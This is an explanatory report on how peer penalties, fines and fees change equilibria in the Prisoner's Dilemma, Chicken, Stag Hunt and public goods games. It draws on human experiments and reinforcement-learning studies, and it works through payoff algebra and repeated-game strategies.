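# Peer penalties as a way to sustain cooperation in social dilemmas

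## What is a peer penalty?

A peer penalty is an action by which one member of a group lowers another member's payoff, usually on condition that the other member took a particular action. The penaliser has no more authority than anyone else in the group, and in most versions it gives up some of its own payoff to impose the penalty. Economists have put peer penalties into laboratory games with paid volunteers, evolutionary biologists have used them in models of how unrelated individuals come to cooperate, and AI researchers have given learning programs the ability to impose them. The penalties are meant to keep a group cooperating when every member would do better by leaving the cooperating to others.

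Peer penalties have rough equivalents in everyday life. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, describe motorists who fought with drivers who pushed into queues at American petrol stations in 1979, and striking British miners who shunned those who kept working. Fighting over a place in a queue harms the fighter, and much of the benefit goes to everyone else who is waiting.

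### Three two-player games

A social dilemma is a game in which individual incentives or fears can lead the players to an outcome worse for all of them than mutual cooperation. ("Game" covers any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do; the players may be people or programs.) In the simplest kind, two players each choose at the same moment to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and four payoffs describe the whole game:

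- R is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- T is what a defector gets against a cooperator.
- S is what a cooperator gets against a defector.
- P is what each player gets if both defect.

The letters R, T, S and P stand for reward, temptation, sucker and punishment. "Punishment" is an unfortunate name here, because P is the payoff when both players defect, and neither imposes it on the other.

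*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts such a game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. The condition 2R > T + S means that two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn less than two who always cooperated. The last condition gives players a reason to defect.

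Three games meet these conditions in different ways. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| D | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| D | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien used these numbers in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, where they gave penalties to reinforcement learners. Other papers use different numbers with the same ordering, and some call Chicken the Snowdrift Game, as *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

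A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. We can find the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, by checking each cell of the payoff table to see whether either player would rather have chosen differently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff from 1 to 1.5 if the other player cooperates, and from −0.5 to 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Chicken has two equilibria, and in each of them one player defects while the other cooperates. Switching would lower the defector's payoff from 4 to 3 and the cooperator's from 1 to 0. Stag Hunt also has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who leaves mutual cooperation drops from 4 to 3, and one who leaves mutual defection drops from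 1 to 0. Cooperating in Stag Hunt is best if the partner also cooperates, but a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate has reason to defect, which is safer.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, quantify two motives for defection, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both are 0.5. In Chicken, greed is 1 and fear is −1, so only greed drives defection, and a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so only fear drives defection. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies the games by the same two motives and allows payoffs to differ between players. A fine on defectors reduces both greed and fear because it lowers the payoff from defection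 whether the partner cooperates or defects. A large enough fine changes which outcomes are equilibria.

### The public goods game

Most experiments on people use a group version. In a public goods game the members contribute to a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone gets an equal share whether or not they put anything in. Fehr and Gächter's design has four players with 20 tokens each. A player who contributes $g_i$ tokens earns

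$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

The 0.4 comes from multiplying the pot by 1.6 and dividing it by four. Each token contributed brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who loses 0.6 overall.

In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, Pfattheicher and Keller (2014) ran the same game with 182 young men and described its payoffs. If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps his 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, he ends with 44 and they end with 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20, and if only one player contributes, he ends with 8. Keeping the tokens earns a player 12 more than contributing them whatever the others do, so free-riding by everyone is the only equilibrium, just as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The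 evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, accordingly treat the public goods game as a Prisoner's Dilemma that allows more players and partial contributions.

### What a penalty consists of

The designer of a penalty must decide who may penalise whom, which action draws the penalty, what the penaliser pays (the fee, $c$), what the target loses (the fine, $f$), and where the fine goes. In a costly penalty, the penaliser pays the fee and receives nothing directly, and no one receives the fine. In a transfer penalty, the fine goes to the penaliser.

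Experimental designs differ on nearly all of these features. Fehr and Gächter let each player assign up to ten points to each other member of the group. Each point removes a tenth of the target's earnings from the round, and the punisher pays a fee that rises from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. If a lone free-rider has earned 44 tokens, each point removes 4.4 tokens, but the first costs the punisher 1 token and the tenth costs another 5. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, kept the prices fixed and let players choose only whether to penalise everyone who had done a certain thing, rather than a particular individual.

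| Design | Fee | Fine | Who receives the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter | 1 to 30 tokens, rising with severity | 10% to 100% of the target's earnings that round | nobody |
| Pfattheicher and Keller | 1 unit | 3 units | nobody |
| Traulsen and colleagues | €0.50 per target | €1.00 | nobody |
| Schmid and colleagues | none | 2 in the two-player games | the penaliser |

Players can often choose which action to penalise. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a player can assign penalty points to the most generous member of the group, and Schmid and colleagues' agents can name cooperation as the action to penalise. Designs like these allow antisocial penalties, which are penalties on agents that cooperated.

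### Three timings

An agent can choose which action to penalise before it knows what its partner is doing. In the design by Schmid and colleagues, each agent chooses its own move and, at the same time, which of its partner's moves to penalise, if any. Two moves and three penalty settings (cooperation, defection, none) give six combined actions. The partner is fined only if its move matches the one named. If such a penalty carries a fee, the designer must also decide whether the agent owes it for naming a move or only for a match. The choice makes a considerable difference in a group where nearly everyone cooperates, because agents that penalise defection pay almost nothing there if they owe the fee only for a match.

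Alternatively, an agent can penalise after seeing the action. In experiments on people, the players usually contribute, the experimenter shows them who gave what, and then they decide whether to spend money on penalties. By that point the defection has happened, so a player who cares only about money and will not meet the same people again has no reason to pay. Game theorists reach this conclusion by backward induction, which means working out the last decision and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. A defector who reasons the same way will expect no penalty.

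The remaining possibility is a rule that the agent fixes before play ("if you defect, I pay the fee and you lose the fine") and then always carries out, with no chance to reconsider. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), call a promise or threat that depends on another's action a conditional commitment. They note that something has to hold the agent to it, either by changing its incentives or by removing the option of backing out. Akdeniz and van Veelen explain the appeal with a game in which one player proposes how to divide 4 euros and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who will accept any positive sum is offered very little, while one who is known to refuse less than 2 euros is offered 2 and never has to refuse. They concede that it is fair to doubt whether anyone can bind themselves like this, since a player who only seemed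 committed would do even better.

Agreeing on penalties beforehand may also work better than punishing offenders after the fact. In the models that *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes, prior agreements on penalties for non-cooperation led to more cooperation and took fewer resources to enforce.

### One round, worked through

In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, the fee is 0.3, the fine is 1, and the penaliser owes the fee only if its partner defected. Agent A cooperates and penalises defection, while Agent B never penalises.

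| | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B defects, A does not penalise | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B defects, A penalises | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Defecting would gain B 0.5 without the penalty, but the fine of 1 turns that gain into a loss of 0.5. If B expects the penalty and cooperates, A loses nothing and the pair earn 2 in total. If B defects anyway, the penalty leaves both worse off and lowers their total from 1 to −0.3. In the worst case, both agents defect and penalise each other. Each then loses 0.3 by imposing a penalty and 1 by receiving one, for a payoff of −1.3 apiece.

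Whether B has reason to expect the penalty depends on when A decides to impose it. B can count on it under a standing rule. If A decides only after seeing B defect, A must choose between −0.5 without the penalty and −0.8 with it, and in a single round A gains nothing by giving up the extra 0.3. A transfer penalty would change that choice, because A would pay 0.3, collect 1 and finish with 0.2.

### What peer penalties are not

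When players meet repeatedly, a player can answer defection by defecting in the next round. This retaliation needs no new action and no fee, and with two players it can be enough to sustain cooperation. In a group, it also harms the players who cooperated. If a player in the four-person public goods game stops contributing in protest, each of the others loses 8 tokens and the protester gains 12, so an onlooker could easily mistake the protest for free-riding. A penalty can target the free-rider alone, and the penaliser can keep contributing.

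Peers can also reward cooperation instead of penalising defection. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020), agents can give payoff to one another, in one version out of their own and in others from a special budget. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues), each agent learns how much to reward others by working out how the reward will affect what they learn. Rewarding cooperation uses up payoff for as long as the cooperation lasts, whereas penalising defection uses it up only when someone defects. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern in a program that learned to hand out both rewards and penalties. It first rewarded cooperation, which was then rare and so took little payoff to reward, and switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common.

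Exclusion stops a player from earning for a while. The agents in Lupu and Precup's experiment gather apples and can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 frames. The target loses no points directly, but it misses the apples it would have gathered in that time. The beam also leaves more apples for the agent that fired it, so researchers disagree on how to classify such beams. Schmid and colleagues list it among earlier penalty mechanisms, while Leibo and colleagues, whose agents had a similar beam, treated frequent use of it as defection.

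Central fines come from an authority. In Baumann and colleagues' study, this authority is a program outside the game that monitors the players and adjusts their payoffs to raise the total. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, the players could fund such an authority by paying €0.50 into a "police" before they knew whether anyone would defect. Economists and biologists call this pool punishment. Its supporters pay the same amount however many players defect, even if none do, while peer penalisers pay per defector.

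### How a program learns to play

Most experiments with programs use some form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent keeps a running estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how well each action $a$ pays in each state $s$. After every round it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards what happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

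where $r$ is the payoff just received, $s'$ is the state that follows, the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future payoffs count. In their two-player games Schmid and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that starts with every estimate at zero and defects on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises its estimate for defecting to 0.3; with a fine of 1 the estimate would rise only to 0.1. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, and in these experiments the random choices dwindled from all of them to almost none over 4,000 rounds. An *independent* Q-learner treats the other agents as part of its environment and, as Leibo and colleagues put it in describing their own agents, does no reasoning about how the others learn. It cannot work out that a penalty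 today might teach its partner to cooperate tomorrow. If the penalty has a fee, the agent registers the fee at once, and any benefit has to reach it through the payoffs of later rounds.

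## How do penalties change the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken?

The easiest case to analyse is a standing rule: both players penalise every defection and neither can back out, so the threat is credible by assumption. A player whose partner defects pays the fee $c$, and a player who defects loses the fine $f$. The player's payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
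| Player cooperates | $R$ | $S - c$ |
| Player defects | $T - f$ | $P - f - c$ |

To find the player's best move, we compare the two entries in each column. If the partner cooperates, cooperating pays more when $R > T - f$, which means $f > T - R$. If the partner defects, cooperating pays more when

$$S - c > P - f - c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f > P - S.$$

The fee can make players poorer, but it doesn't affect which move is better. A player owes the fee when its partner defects, and the amount is the same whether the player itself cooperated or defected.

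Once the fine $f$ exceeds both greed ($T - R$) and fear ($P - S$), cooperation is dominant, meaning that it pays more whatever the partner does. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium.

| Game | Greed ($T - R$) | Fear ($P - S$) | Fine that makes cooperation dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | above 1 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | above 1 |

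### Prisoner's Dilemma: a threshold

With a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.3, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | −0.8, 0.5 |
| D | 0.5, −0.8 | −1.3, −1.3 |

Cooperating now pays 0.5 more than defecting in either column. Both players cooperate, and since nobody defects, nobody pays a fee or a fine.

A fine that is slightly too small leaves both players worse off than no fine. At 0.4, defecting still yields 0.1 more than cooperating, so both players defect, penalise each other and finish with −0.7 each, compared with 0 without penalties. Raising the fine to 0.6 increases each player's payoff to 1.

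Greed and fear are equal in this example, so the fine outweighs both at once. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, a rising fine outweighs one before the other, and the players face a different game in between. Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe these changes by imagining a tax on each cell of the payoff table. Removing only greed produces a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is possible but depends on trust, while removing only fear produces Chicken. Removing both produces a harmony game, in which cooperation is the dominant strategy.

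### Chicken: a gradual effect

In Chicken, a fine below 1 does not remove the two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates. With a fine of 0.6 and a fee of 0.3, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3.4, more than the 3 from cooperating. The cooperator gets 0.7 and would get −0.9 by defecting too.

The small fine does have an effect if the players have no way to settle who gives way. Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with some probability $q$ that leaves the other indifferent between its two moves. With these payoffs,

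$$q = \frac{1 + f}{2}.$$

Without a fine, each player cooperates half the time and expects a payoff of 2. A fine of 0.6 raises cooperation to 80%, and with a fee of 0.3 the expected payoff rises to 2.54. At a fine of 1, the players always cooperate. Helbing and Lozano's population model gives the same result, with $q$ as the share of cooperators. The population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and $q$ rises smoothly as the incentives improve.

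The fine that players need depends on what cooperation costs them. *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013) reports an economic experiment with a five-player game of the Chicken type, in which a punisher paid one unit whatever the size of the fine. When the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperating was high (0.8), there was almost no cooperation without punishment, and higher fines gradually raised it above the level reached with a mild fine. When the ratio was 0.2, the typical group with punishment already had four cooperators and one defector. The experiment doesn't test the formula above, because it used a group game with optional punishers rather than a two-player game with a standing rule, but both imply that the right fine depends on how severe the dilemma is.

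### Stag Hunt: less trust needed

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of Stag Hunt, so a fine only has to overcome each player's fear that the other will defect. A fine above 1 removes the bad equilibrium, mutual defection.

A smaller fine reduces the trust that cooperation requires. If a player thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $q$, its expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 4q - (1-q)c, \qquad \text{defect: } 3q + (1-q)(1-c) - f.$$

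The fee cancels again, and cooperating is better when

$$q > \frac{1 - f}{2}.$$

In the Stag Hunt without a penalty, cooperating is the better choice only if the player thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. A fine of 0.6 lowers that threshold to 20%.

The same figure applies to a population in which strategies spread when their payoffs are above average. Helbing and Lozano show that such a population moves to full cooperation if the initial share of cooperators is above a tipping point, and to full defection if it is below. A fine of 0.6 lowers that tipping point from 50% to 20%.

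An experiment by Baumann and colleagues illustrates how much the starting point matters. Their Stag Hunt had different payoffs but the same threshold of one half. Both learners began with a 25% probability of cooperating and repeatedly adjusted it in whichever direction raised their expected payoff. Because they started below that threshold, they drifted towards defection, as expected, and after 4,000 rounds the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004%. Without any penalties, the Q-learners that Schmid and colleagues trained on Stag Hunt did nearly as well as possible. The difference is probably partly because these learners began by choosing at random, so their partners cooperated about half the time at first.

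Stag Hunt is also the game where a temporary penalty can have a lasting effect. Once both players expect each other to cooperate, neither has a reason to stop cooperating, even if the fine disappears. Baumann and colleagues tested this by switching off the central program that had handed out rewards and penalties, then letting the learners play another 4,000 rounds.

| Probability of mutual cooperation | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
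|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the program | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

After the incentives ended, cooperation survived in Stag Hunt and collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Chicken figure is an average over ten runs that varied widely (standard deviation 29 percentage points). Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of Chicken without incentives, so one or both learners had reason to start defecting again. The incentives came from an outside program and included rewards, but the reasoning depends only on the payoffs the learners faced, so a peer penalty that changed those payoffs in the same way should have the same aftereffects.

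### When only cooperators penalise

The fee cancels only because defectors penalise too. Many models give the job to cooperators alone. In Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, a punisher always cooperates and pays to penalise anyone who defects on it, while two defectors leave each other alone. In this report's notation, the payoffs for a population of punishers and defectors are:

| | Partner is a punisher | Partner is a defector |
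|---|---|---|
| Punisher | $R$ | $S - c$ |
| Defector | $T - f$ | $P$ |

Now only a player who cooperates with a defector pays the fee, so players can avoid it by defecting. This raises fear from $P - S$ to $P - S + c$. No fine reduces fear, because defectors don't fine each other. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma however large the fine. A fine above $T - R$ makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium as well, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Helbing and Lozano reach the same conclusion about costly punishment by cooperators.

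In the example Prisoner's Dilemma with a fee of 0.3 and a fine of 1, being a punisher is worthwhile for a player only if it thinks its partner is at least 62% likely to be one too. Tripling the fine lowers this threshold to 24%. Under the standing rule for everyone, a fine of 1 was enough whatever the player believed.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, found something similar among Q-learners on a 100 by 100 grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Greed and fear were both only 0.1. The agents learned whether to cooperate but not whether to penalise. Each cooperator automatically penalised the defectors around it with a probability of 0.2. Without penalties, about 47% of the agents cooperated. With a fee of 0.4, fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 reduced cooperation to almost zero, while fines of 0.63 to 0.65 eventually produced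 a high level of cooperation.

With a one-in-five chance of a penalty, a fine of 0.6 reduces a defector's payoff by an average of 0.12 for each cooperating neighbour, which is more than the 0.1 it gains by defecting on a cooperator. But a cooperator also loses an average of 0.08 in fees for each defecting neighbour, and it can avoid those fees by defecting too. At a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.525, identical settings led to widespread cooperation in one run and almost total defection in another, depending on whether early clusters of cooperators survived and grew. We would expect this from a Stag Hunt, in which starting conditions determine which of two outcomes occurs.

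Compensating the victims can also reduce fear. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025) model a sanction that takes payoff from a player who defects on a cooperator and gives some fraction of it to the cooperator. This is a partial transfer penalty with no fee. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma with $R = 1$, $T = 2$, $S = -0.6$ and $P = 0$, and vary the sanction from zero to all of the defector's gain.

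If the cooperator receives 20% of what the defector loses, even the strongest sanction only turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. At 40%, the game becomes a Stag Hunt when the sanction takes half the defector's payoff and a harmony game when it takes three quarters. At 80%, increasing the sanction removes the fear of being exploited before it removes the temptation to exploit, so the game becomes Chicken and then a harmony game.

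### Naming an action in advance

Under a standing rule, players don't decide whether to penalise. Suppose instead that each player chooses a move and, at the same time, names a move to penalise, as Schmid and colleagues' agents do. Unlike those agents, a player pays a fee if the other player makes the named move, and nobody receives the other player's fine.

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the partner cooperates and names defection. With a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.3, a player's six options pay as follows:

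| Player's choice | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, name defection | $R$ | 1 |
| Cooperate, name nothing | $R$ | 1 |
| Cooperate, name cooperation | $R - c$ | 0.7 |
| Defect, name defection | $T - f$ | 0.5 |
| Defect, name nothing | $T - f$ | 0.5 |
| Defect, name cooperation | $T - f - c$ | 0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate and name defection if $f \geq T - R$, which means a fine of at least 0.5, because neither player can then gain by doing anything else. Fear doesn't affect this condition, since neither player expects the other to defect. The players also pay no fees as long as the threat deters defection.

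The weakness is in the first two rows, which give the same payoff. A player who stops naming defection loses nothing if its partner cooperates and saves the fee if its partner defects. Naming nothing therefore weakly dominates naming defection, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. The partner learns what the player named only after choosing, so the name can't influence that choice within a single round.

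A small chance of error breaks the tie. If each player defects by mistake once in a hundred rounds, a player who names defection as the move to fine loses an average of 0.003 a round and gains nothing from the fine in that round. If that player drops the threat to avoid the loss, its partner can defect without a fine and earn 1.5 instead of 1. In a two-player game, no equilibrium that relies on a weakly dominated choice holds if players occasionally make mistakes.

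If players owed the fee whenever they named a move, not only when there was a match, they would save 0.3 in every round by naming nothing, so "cooperate and name defection" would no longer be an equilibrium.

Mutual defection without penalties also remains an equilibrium, whatever the fine. A player who switches to cooperation moves from 0 to −0.5, and one who keeps defecting but chooses to penalise defection pays a fee of 0.3 and gains nothing. The same is true in Stag Hunt. In Chicken, the two equilibria in which one player defects and the other gives way survive, because the player who gives way would only lose the fee by penalising the defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, optional penalties therefore add mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, whereas the standing rule, with a large enough fine, removes mutual defection as one.

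### Penalties that enforce defection

So far the players have penalised defection, but the mechanism also allows them to penalise cooperation. If both players defect and name cooperation as the action to penalise, neither pays a fee or a fine, and each gets $P$. A player who switches to cooperation gets $S - f$. Mutual defection with cooperation penalised is therefore an equilibrium whenever $f \geq S - P$, which is true of any fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

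In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome, and without penalties it isn't an equilibrium. A fine of at least 1 on cooperation makes it one, so two players can be stuck there with 0 each. The same minimum fine on defection would support mutual cooperation, which would give them 3 each.

A standing rule that fines cooperation does similar damage in Stag Hunt. With a fine of $f$, a player does better by cooperating only if the probability that its partner will cooperate is above $(1 + f)/2$, so a fine of 0.6 raises the threshold from 50% to 80%. Above a fine of 1, defection becomes dominant, and the players get 1 each instead of the 4 they could have had by cooperating without the fine.

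Players can also use penalties to exploit one another. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A defects and penalises defection, while B cooperates and penalises nothing. A gets 1.5 and B gets −0.5. B would do better by defecting if there were no penalty, but the fine of 1 would leave it with −1, so it keeps cooperating. A has no reason to change either. Many of Schmid and colleagues' agents went through a phase of defecting while penalising defection early in training, though in their design the penaliser also stood to collect the fine.

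A fine of 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or 1 in the other two games, can make any of the four outcomes an equilibrium if each player penalises the move that the other isn't making. Peer penalties can therefore sustain a pattern of behaviour, but which pattern depends on what the players choose to penalise.

Ke and colleagues show that badly aimed sanctions can make defection stable even in a game without a dilemma. In one of their examples, $T = 0.9$, $S = 0.6$, $R = 1$ and $P = 0$, so cooperation is dominant without sanctions. The sanction then takes as much from the exploited cooperator as from the defector. At full strength, a cooperator facing a defector gets −0.3, less than the 0 it would get by defecting, so universal defection becomes stable. Sanctions in their model grow stronger as defection spreads, so universal defection keeps them at full strength. Full cooperation also remains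 stable, and the population can end up at either, depending on where it starts.

### Repeated play after the dilemma has gone

A large enough fine under a standing rule makes cooperation the only equilibrium of a single round, but not necessarily of a game that the same players repeat. By the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of average payoffs in a repeated game. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, worked out what this means for a dilemma that extra rewards or penalties have turned into a harmony game.

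Komatsu considered players who remember only the previous round and follow fixed rules without randomising. Three strategies are equilibria when both players use them:

- *Always cooperate.* This is an equilibrium however little the players care about the future.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift.* The player cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Two such players cooperate until one of them slips, then both defect for a round and return to cooperation.
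- *Frequent Handshake.* The player cooperates only if both players defected last time. Two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

The last of these seems perverse, since cooperating would pay more in every single round. We can see why it holds together from the payoffs in Komatsu's experiments, $R = 3$, $T = 2$, $S = 1$ and $P = 0$. After a round of mutual cooperation, the partner is about to defect. If the player defects too, it gets 0 now and 3 in the next round. If it cooperates, it gets 1 now, but the partner will cooperate again only after a round in which both defect, so the player has delayed the next 3. A player who values the next round at more than half as much as the present one does better to go along with the pattern. The general condition is

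$$\gamma > \frac{S - P}{R - S},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For win-stay, lose-shift it is $\gamma > (S - P)/(R - P)$, or one third with these payoffs.

The penalised Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, with its fine of 1 and fee of 0.3, is also a harmony game by Komatsu's definition. Its payoffs give thresholds of about 0.28 for Frequent Handshake and 0.22 for win-stay, lose-shift under the two conditions, so players who care even moderately about the future could settle into either. Under Frequent Handshake, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection would earn them an average of −0.15 a round, which is worse than the 0 they would get from constant defection without penalties. A larger fine helps because it lowers the payoff from mutual defection. At a fee of 0.3, a fine of 2.3 or more rules out Frequent Handshake, although a fine of only 0.5 was needed to make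 cooperation dominant.

Komatsu then ran pairs of independent Q-learners for 10 million rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95, to see which of these strategies they would learn. The agents' initial estimates were either all zero or biased towards one of the two less obvious strategies, and at first the agents chose at random either 100% or 2% of the time. Each row shows in how many of 1,000 trials both agents learned the same strategy.

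| Initial estimates | Initial rate of random choice | Always cooperate | Win-stay, lose-shift | Frequent Handshake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted to win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted to Frequent Handshake | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All zero | 2% | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| Tilted to win-stay, lose-shift | 2% | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| Tilted to Frequent Handshake | 2% | 0 | 7 | 993 |

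Agents that explored widely at first always learned to cooperate, whatever their initial estimates. Komatsu suggests this is because a partner choosing at random doesn't react to the agent's last move, so the agent learns the best move for a single round. Agents that explored little mostly kept their starting strategy. Only 13 of the 1,000 pairs that started with estimates of zero and explored little learned Frequent Handshake, so it seems unlikely to arise often by chance in a game this simple. The risk is greater with agents that bring habits from earlier training and then explore very little.

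The result also makes it harder to judge whether a penalty is large enough. Komatsu points out that if agents in a more complicated environment kept defecting, a researcher would struggle to tell whether they had learned a strategy of this kind or hadn't finished learning.

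## Why would an agent pay to penalise another?

A fine deters defection only if the potential defector believes someone will pay to impose it. A standing rule guarantees this, but an agent free to decide after seeing the defection needs a reason to pay.

### A single encounter

Suppose two agents play the example Prisoner's Dilemma once ($R = 1$, $T = 1.5$, $S = -0.5$, $P = 0$). After seeing each other's moves, each can pay 0.3 to fine the other 1. An agent gains nothing by paying, whether its partner exploited it or both defected, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff never pays.

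Each agent expects no penalty, by backward induction, so both defect as they would without penalties. A bigger fine doesn't help, because a selfish agent won't give up 0.3 of its own payoff even to impose a fine of 100.

As with penalties named in advance, a fine of at least 0.5 still allows a Nash equilibrium in which both agents cooperate and plan to penalise any defection. But an agent would not carry out the penalty if the other did defect. Game theorists exclude such plans by looking for a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which each player's strategy remains its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is mutual defection without penalties.

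Playing a known number of rounds doesn't change the result. Nobody penalises at the end of the last round, so both players defect in it whatever happened earlier. Paying to penalise in the round before can't improve the last round, so nobody does it then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

This unravelling happens because the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium. Chicken has two, and a player gets 4 in one and 1 in the other. The players could expect a victim to get 4 in the final round if it has penalised and 1 if it hasn't. A victim that gives up 0.3 to penalise then gains 3 more in the final round, so the threat is credible before that round.

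The argument also assumes that the agent does not value punishing in itself, receives none of the fine and gains nothing later from having paid. People often pay to punish even in one-off encounters, and a penaliser that keeps the fine can profit immediately. A selfish agent that keeps none of the fine has a reason to pay only if it benefits in later rounds.

### Repeated encounters

If two agents are likely to meet again, a victim may gain by paying, as long as the future is better when it pays than when it doesn't. The following strategy makes it so:

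- Both players cooperate.
- If one player defects alone, the victim pays the fee to fine it, and both return to cooperation in the next round.
- If the victim doesn't pay, both defect in every later round and nobody penalises.

(If both defect at once, they ignore it and go back to cooperating.) We can read the discount factor $\gamma$ here as the probability that there will be another round.

A player who considers defecting knows that the victim will fine it and that cooperation will then resume. Its future is the same either way, so it compares only the current payoffs, $T - f$ and $R$. Cooperating is at least as good when

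$$f \geq T - R,$$

which is 0.5 in the example. The victim of a defection compares paying the fee and cooperating from then on with saving the fee and defecting from then on:

$$-c + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma \geq \frac{c}{R - P + c}.$$

With a fee of 0.3, the discount factor must be at least 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. If a victim fails to pay, both players defect from then on, and neither can gain by being the only one to stop, so the strategy is subgame perfect.

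Players can also sustain cooperation without penalties by answering any defection with permanent defection. A player then cooperates if

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P},$$

which is 0.33 here. Under either strategy, a player gives something up now to keep earning $R$ instead of $P$. Without penalties, it gives up the temptation to defect, which is worth $T - R$. With penalties, the victim gives up the fee. Penalties therefore require less patience only if the fee is smaller than $T - R$. In this game the advantage disappears once $c$ exceeds 0.5.

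| Response to a lone defection | Lowest discount factor | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 0.33 | 0 each in every later round |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.50 | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation |
| Penalty with a fee of 0.3 | 0.23 | cooperation |
| Penalty with a fee of 0.5 | 0.33 | cooperation |
| Penalty with a fee of 0.8 | 0.44 | cooperation |

Penalties also allow cooperation to recover after a mistake. If players respond with permanent defection, a single mistake ends cooperation for good, whereas with a penalty the pair earn −0.3 in the round of the mistake and 2 in the next. Win-stay, lose-shift also restores cooperation, but it requires a discount factor of 0.5, which is higher than a penalty requires at any fee below 1. A penalty with a fee between 0.5 and 1 may therefore still be worth using, even though permanent defection would require less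 patience.

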